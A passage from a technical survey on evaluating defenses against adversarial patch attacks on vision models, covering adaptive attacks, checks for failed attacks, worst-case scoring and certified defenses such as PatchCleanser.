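The adaptive patches did better against NutNet but were weaker against the bare detector. To explain this, the designers measured the angle between the gradients of the two losses and found it was always more than 90 degrees. They concluded that a patch can't easily fool the detector and evade NutNet at once.

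This measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. Unless the two gradients are exactly opposite, some small step improves both losses. When the attack converges, the gradients must be opposite, because the sum of the losses stops falling only where their gradients cancel. This is true even if the final patch completely defeats the defense. A better attack would penalize the reconstruction error only above NutNet's threshold, since lowering it further doesn't help, and would try many values of α.

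Wang and colleagues also used penalties to test APEX, which resembles PAD. It first runs the detector with a low confidence threshold of 0.1 to find boxes that might contain a person. In each box, it combines a mutual-information heat map with a map of unusual edges, then keeps the SAM segments that overlap the hot region by more than 70%. Their threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the defense, and they designed three adaptive attacks:

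- The first adds the number of boxes above a confidence threshold, so that APEX has fewer regions to search.
- The second adds the differences in mean and standard deviation between the blurred patch and its background.
- The third adds both.

The first penalty counts boxes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, like a thresholded mask's. As written, the first attack therefore takes the same steps as the ordinary attack, and the third takes the same steps as the second. The code may use a smooth version of the count, but the published formula doesn't.

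Wang and colleagues call the second penalty a mutual information loss, but it contains no mutual information. Rearranging the pixels in a region leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged but can greatly change the region's mutual information with a neighboring region. They also describe a way to disrupt the edge map, but none of the three formulas has a term for it. All three attacks leave out SAM, the overlap rule and the inpainting.

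APEX restored AP to slightly below its level under the ordinary attack, and Wang and colleagues claim only "partial robustness". They argue that penalties can weaken a patch's statistical anomalies but not remove them entirely. Even if that is true, an attacker only needs to get the anomalies below the cutoff. They also point out that the adaptive attacks took longer, up to 50 seconds per epoch instead of 18. Over 500 epochs, that is up to about seven hours instead of two and a half, which would hardly deter an attacker.

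Other recent defenses have more thresholds or filters. Saliuitl, by Victorica and colleagues, tracks how an image's features change across a set of thresholds, and *SpaNN* (2025) also uses many saliency thresholds. An attack needs a surrogate for each threshold. *AntiStyler* masks pixels whose style looks random and cleans up the mask with spatial filters, some of which may already be differentiable.

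### An attack designed by hand

A pipeline can also fail against an attacker who simply understands its rules. In *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) built a defense from three hand-made checks. The defense blacks out large rectangles with too much fine detail, blacks out pixels surrounded by many saturated colors, and replaces colors that are rare in the training images. They tested it on simulated street scenes with Faster R-CNN.

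The defense's own evaluation included an adaptive attack that used gradients and, after each step, moved the patch's colors back into the range the defense allows. It left mAP at 43.33%, almost the same as the 44.33% under a non-adaptive attack and the 44.67% on clean images. An outside evaluation team used a simpler attack. They made the patch gray, which avoids the color checks, and divided it with a white cross eight pixels wide so that it no longer formed one large detailed rectangle. This reduced mAP to 38.00%, compared with 19.33% for an undefended detector under attack.

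The defense still helped against the gray patch, but its robustness was at least five points lower than the designers had measured with their own attack. Feng and colleagues wrote that how to evaluate complex preprocessing properly "remains an open question".

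## How can one tell real robustness from a failed attack?

When an attack on a removal pipeline fails, either no successful patch exists or the attack missed it, and the accuracy score is the same in both cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists about two dozen checks for missed attacks, each of which would have exposed flaws in published evaluations, but warns that a useless defense could still pass them all. Some of the checks need changes for a pipeline with a mask, because the defense can look robust when the attack's patch never gets past the mask.

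### Comparing the gradient with finite differences

A finite difference estimates a slope without backpropagation, by changing the input and measuring how much the loss changes. It can reveal two kinds of problem.

To find programming errors, the evaluator freezes the mask, changes one visible patch pixel by a tiny amount, and compares the resulting change in loss with the change predicted from the gradient. The two should agree closely because the pipeline is differentiable when the mask is frozen and the fill is constant.

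Testing the surrogate requires steps large enough to change the mask. The one-pixel defense from earlier removes the pixel if its brightness exceeds 0.6. If the pixel starts at 0.9, darkening it by 0.01 changes nothing, but darkening it by 0.35 unmasks it and raises the loss from 0 to 0.55, an average slope of about −1.57. The surrogate with the identity at the threshold gave −0.41, which has the right sign, unlike the +1 from using the identity for the whole defense.

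Changing a single pixel of a real patch seldom changes the mask. The evaluator can instead change the whole patch in the surrogate's direction, try several step sizes, and compare the real loss with the loss after random changes of the same size. If the surrogate does no better than random changes at any step size, it is not guiding the attack.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) automates six checks of this kind. The first flags any input whose gradient is zero, so it would catch plain PGD when a mask blocks the gradient. It would not catch a bad surrogate, which gives a nonzero gradient in the wrong direction. The paper suggests fixing zero gradients with BPDA using the identity, but this can itself be a bad surrogate if the identity replaces the whole defense. The fifth indicator is more useful here because it flags a patch that fools the surrogate but not the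 real pipeline.

### Plotting the loss

The evaluator should plot the real defense's loss at every step, together with the share of the patch that the mask covers.

| What the plots show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is flat from the start and the mask covers the patch | No gradient gets through the mask | A surrogate at the threshold, or starting from the original pixels |
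| The loss rises, then drops as the mask appears | The attack ignores detection | A surrogate that includes the localizer |
| The loss jumps up and down | The surrogate oversteps the mask's boundary, or the defense is random | Smaller steps, another temperature, or more draws |
| The loss is still rising at the end | Too few steps | Twice as many steps |
| Restarts end at very different losses | The attack often gets stuck | More restarts and other starting patches |

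*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack more successful, and reports that ten or more random starting points work well. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and call an attack unfinished if the last 10 steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. A patch stuck behind the mask would look finished by this measure because its loss no longer changes, so the plot needs to show the mask as well.

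They also found that the PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last image, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Xu and colleagues attacked PatchZero with one of these libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. If their version had this flaw, some of PatchZero's PGD scores are too high.

### Do larger patches do more harm?

If one region contains another, an attacker with the larger region can fill the extra area with the original pixels, so robust accuracy can't be higher for the larger region. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack on the larger region missed patches that would have succeeded.

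PatchZero's accuracy on UCF101 videos under adaptive AutoPGD rose from 73.3% to 76.2% when the patches grew from 5% to 10% of the frame, while the undefended model's accuracy fell from 18.8% to 0%. This looks like a failed attack, but the rise is only six of 202 videos, and the patches were placed at random, so the larger ones did not always contain the smaller ones. Accuracy with the ground-truth mask also rose, by three videos. Chance could explain both increases, and a test with nested patches would settle the question.

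SAC's adaptive scores on COCO were 43.6%, 44.0% and 39.2% mAP for patches with sides of 75, 100 and 125 pixels. The small rise at 100 pixels is within the variation between runs.

The most extreme version of this check lets the patch cover the whole image. The attacker can then paste in an ordinary photograph of something else, which a good localizer should not remove, so accuracy should fall almost to zero. If the gradient attack can't achieve this with the whole image, its failure with 2% of the image is little evidence that the defense is robust.

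### Attacks without the pipeline's gradient

A query-only attack uses the pipeline's outputs but not its gradient. An attacker with full knowledge can also run it, so the gradient attack should do at least as well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes this comparison image by image. If the query-only attack succeeds on more than a few images where the gradient attack fails, the gradient is probably misleading.

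Many such attacks estimate a gradient from pairs of real losses:

g ≈ average over u of u · [L(P + σu) − L(P − σu)] / 2σ

Here u is a random noise pattern and σ sets its size. If the mask differs between the two runs, the difference in loss includes the effect of that change, which an ordinary gradient misses. The estimate is noisy, so these attacks can need more than 100,000 queries for one image. They also tend to fail against randomized defenses, so their failure there is weak evidence of robustness.

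Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attack can be much stronger when it doesn't rely only on the local gradient. One of the thirteen defenses they attacked, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its loss consists of plateaus separated by jumps, much like the loss of a defense that thresholds its mask. Their attack averaged over 20,000 random changes to the image and reduced accuracy to 0% for the basic model and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defense's original paper had reported 13.1% and 50.0%.

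Plain random search is another useful check, but random pixel noise is a poor choice for a removal pipeline because many localizers are designed to detect it. Crops from other photographs and smooth patterns are more likely to avoid being masked.

A transfer attack optimizes the patch against a different model and then tries it on the pipeline. If it beats the direct attack, the direct attack is flawed. If it fails, one can conclude much less, because according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and success depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

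Recent work suggests optimizing the attack on another defense of the same type. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked one diffusion purifier and reused the images against other purifiers based on filtering, compression or diffusion. The attacks made faint changes to the whole image, at most 4/255 per pixel, and succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers protected the same classifier. The same approach could help test a pipeline like PAD, which still lacks a published gradient attack. An evaluator could optimize patches through a trained segmenter and then test them on PAD.

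### Attacking the parts, then the whole

If an attack on the whole pipeline fails, the evaluator can attack the parts separately to find out which one stopped it. One test is to turn the localizer off and attack only the downstream model. If that fails, the attack is too weak to test the defense. Another is to attack only the localizer, trying to push its scores for a typical adversarial patch below the threshold. If that fails, the localizer may be robust, or its scores may be so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero.

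If separate attacks on the detector and the model both succeed but the combined attack fails, patches that avoid detection may be too weak to fool the model, or the combined loss may be harder to optimize. The evaluator can test for an optimization failure by planting a successful patch and checking whether the attack finds it.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built a test that detects when an attack is too weak to evaluate a defended classifier. They keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one that has two classes. They train this layer on random variations of one image, with slightly changed versions in one class and versions changed by the full allowed amount in the other. If the layer separates the two classes perfectly, every fully changed version is an adversarial example for the original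 image, and an attack that can't find any fails the test. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed, while the stronger attacks that broke those defenses passed. To check whether the test is too easy, they also run a random search with about the same number of tries.

For defenses that reject suspicious inputs, Zimmermann and colleagues run two versions of their test. In the first, the detector does not flag the planted examples. An attack that ignores the detector can still pass this version if the detector rarely flags anything, so the second version requires the attack to find examples that the detector does flag.

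A removal pipeline would need its own version of the test. The evaluator could generate random patches, keep those the localizer misses, and train the new last layer to separate images with these patches from the clean image. The reversed version would plant patches that the localizer marks, and let only marked patches reach the model.

### Scoring each image by its worst attack

An evaluation needs attacks that differ from one another. Xu and colleagues trained a version of PatchZero on AutoPGD patches, and its ImageNet accuracy was about 81% under both PGD and AutoPGD but only 67.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. None of these attacks was adaptive. An evaluator who had already used PGD would have learned nothing new about this version by adding AutoPGD. In an adaptive test, changing the surrogate is likely to help more than trying another PGD variant with the same one.

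The evaluator then has to combine the results. Suppose three attacks each target the same ten images.

| Attack | Images it fools | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Identity at the threshold | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| Sigmoid at the threshold | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Query-only | 1, 5 | 8 |
| Worst attack for each image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

The average accuracy is 70% and the strongest single attack leaves 60%. But an attacker can use a different method for each image, and only four images survive all three, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this score:

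worst-case accuracy = mean over images of (minimum over attacks of correctness)

Correctness is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The evaluator must save this result for each image under each attack, because the total for each attack doesn't show how many images survived all of them. For example, if the model is right on 7, 6 and 8 of ten images under three attacks, anywhere from one to six images could have survived all three.

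The list of attacks should include the non-adaptive patch and the unchanged image, which take almost no effort to add. If the unchanged image had been on the list, watermarking could not have scored higher on patched images than on clean ones.

Object detectors need a slightly different procedure because mAP pools detections from the whole dataset. The evaluator can keep the patch that causes the highest detector loss on each image, then compute mAP on the patched images. The result is approximate, since the patch with the highest loss isn't always the one that lowers mAP most.

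### How much of the lost performance does a defense restore?

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, because some attacks do more damage than others and some images are harder to recover. One way to put them on a common scale is

restored share = (D − U) / (C − U)

where U is the undefended model's score under attack, D is the defended model's score under attack, and C is the ceiling. The ceiling can be the undefended model's clean score or the ground-truth-mask score. For local gradients smoothing on COCO with 100×100 patches, the non-adaptive share is (35.2 − 14.4) / (49.0 − 14.4) = 20.8 / 34.6, or about 60%.

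| Defense and test | Ceiling | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, COCO | Clean score | 60% | 4% |
| JPEG compression, COCO | Clean score | 66% | 10% |
| SAC, COCO | Clean score | 88% | 86% |
| PatchZero, ImageNet, PGD | Ground-truth mask | 91% | 61% |
| PatchZero, PASCAL VOC, PGD | Ground-truth mask | 96% | 78% |

The share doesn't measure how strong the adaptive attack was, so SAC's 86% is only as reliable as the attack used to obtain it. If a better attack lowers D, the share falls too.

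The adaptive share also depends on the choice of ceiling. On PASCAL VOC, a standard object detection dataset, Xu and colleagues measured an average precision of 49.2% on clean images, 43.0% with the ground-truth mask, 35.1% for PatchZero under adaptive attack and 6.5% without a defense. PatchZero's adaptive share is 78% if the ceiling is the ground-truth mask score and 67% if it is the clean score. The first measures how well the pipeline finds the patch, while the second also includes the precision lost because the patch hides part of the image.

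The share also does not count damage to clean images, where smoothing lowers COCO mAP from 49.0% to 42.7%. It becomes unstable when the attack barely hurts the undefended model, because the denominator is then small. It is negative if the defense lowers performance further.

### Upper and lower bounds

Every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it tests only some of the allowed patches. Adding attacks to the worst-case score can lower that bound but never raise it.

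A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every allowed patch, including those that no attack has found. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which such a proof holds. This is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because an image without a proof may still be classified correctly when attacked.

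Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defense against patches. They let every patch pixel range from 0 to 1 and calculate how much each value inside the network could change. They certify the image if the correct class still scores highest in the worst case at every patch location. The calculated ranges are usually much wider than what a real patch can cause, so the network needs special training for the certificates to be useful.

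*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) limits how many of the network's features a patch can reach. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each final feature depends on an area 483 pixels wide, so a small patch can influence most of them. PatchGuard uses networks whose features each depend on a much smaller area, such as one 17 pixels wide. If the areas for neighboring features are 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide reaches at most six features in each direction. These few features need unusually large values to change the prediction, and PatchGuard masks features with such values. The attacker therefore has to choose between large values, which the defense removes, and small ones, which may not change the prediction. Accuracy on clean images is lower because each feature covers so little of the scene.

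Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid this restriction and work with any image classifier. Their defense slides a mask over a fixed set of positions, chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. It then works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the image once for each mask position. If all predictions agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each prediction that differs from the majority, keeps that mask in place and adds every possible second mask. If all the resulting predictions agree with the differing label, it returns that label. If no label passes, it returns the majority.

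The image is certified if the classifier gives the correct label for every pair of masks on the clean image. This is enough because the mask that covers the patch, m*, hides every patch pixel, so adding any second mask gives the correct label. If another first mask leads to a wrong label, adding m* as the second mask gives the correct label, so the wrong label fails the second round, which requires agreement. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label from m* differs from it, passes the second round, and becomes the output.

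On ImageNet, PatchCleanser was correct on 83.9% of clean images and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls it the state of the art among certified defenses for single-label images. Xu and colleagues compared it with PatchZero on the same classifier under non-adaptive PGD, where PatchZero scored 75.6% and PatchCleanser 64.3%. But PatchZero's adaptive score of 55.5% is an upper bound on its robustness, while PatchCleanser's certified 62.1% is a lower bound. These two numbers come from different classifiers and patch shapes, so they don't prove that PatchCleanser is more robust, but they do make PatchZero's lead doubtful. PatchCleanser is also far slower, taking 758 minutes to process the ImageNet validation set, compared with 12 for PatchZero.

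### What the guarantees assume

PatchCleanser's main guarantee covers one square patch up to a size the defender chooses in advance, though the method can also handle other shapes or several patches with extra computation. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the required mask width as p + s − 1, where p is the largest patch width and s is the distance between mask positions. With p = 32 and s = 10, the mask must be 41 pixels wide. It cannot cover a patch 42 pixels wide, so the proof no longer applies. PatchGuard also assumes a single connected region with a known maximum size.

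He, Ma and colleagues, in *DorPatch* (2024), deliberately broke this assumption by spreading the altered pixels over the image so that the attack still works when a mask hides some of them. The attack fooled PatchCleanser, which sometimes certified the wrong prediction. PatchCleanser's proof is still correct, because its threat model does not cover scattered pixels. The certification check shows only that a label stays the same under every pair of masks, not that the label is right, so it is meaningful only for clean images with known labels. For the same reason, Xiang and colleagues present the 62.1% as an estimate of robustness in use, not as a guarantee for any new image.

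Liu and colleagues proved SAC's covering guarantee only for small segmenter errors, so it is not a certificate of this kind. A certificate for the pipeline would also require proof that no patch can cause a larger error and proof that the detector still gives the right answer after the removal, and SAC has neither. PatchCleanser doesn't need the first proof because its mask positions are fixed in advance, so the patch's content can't change them.
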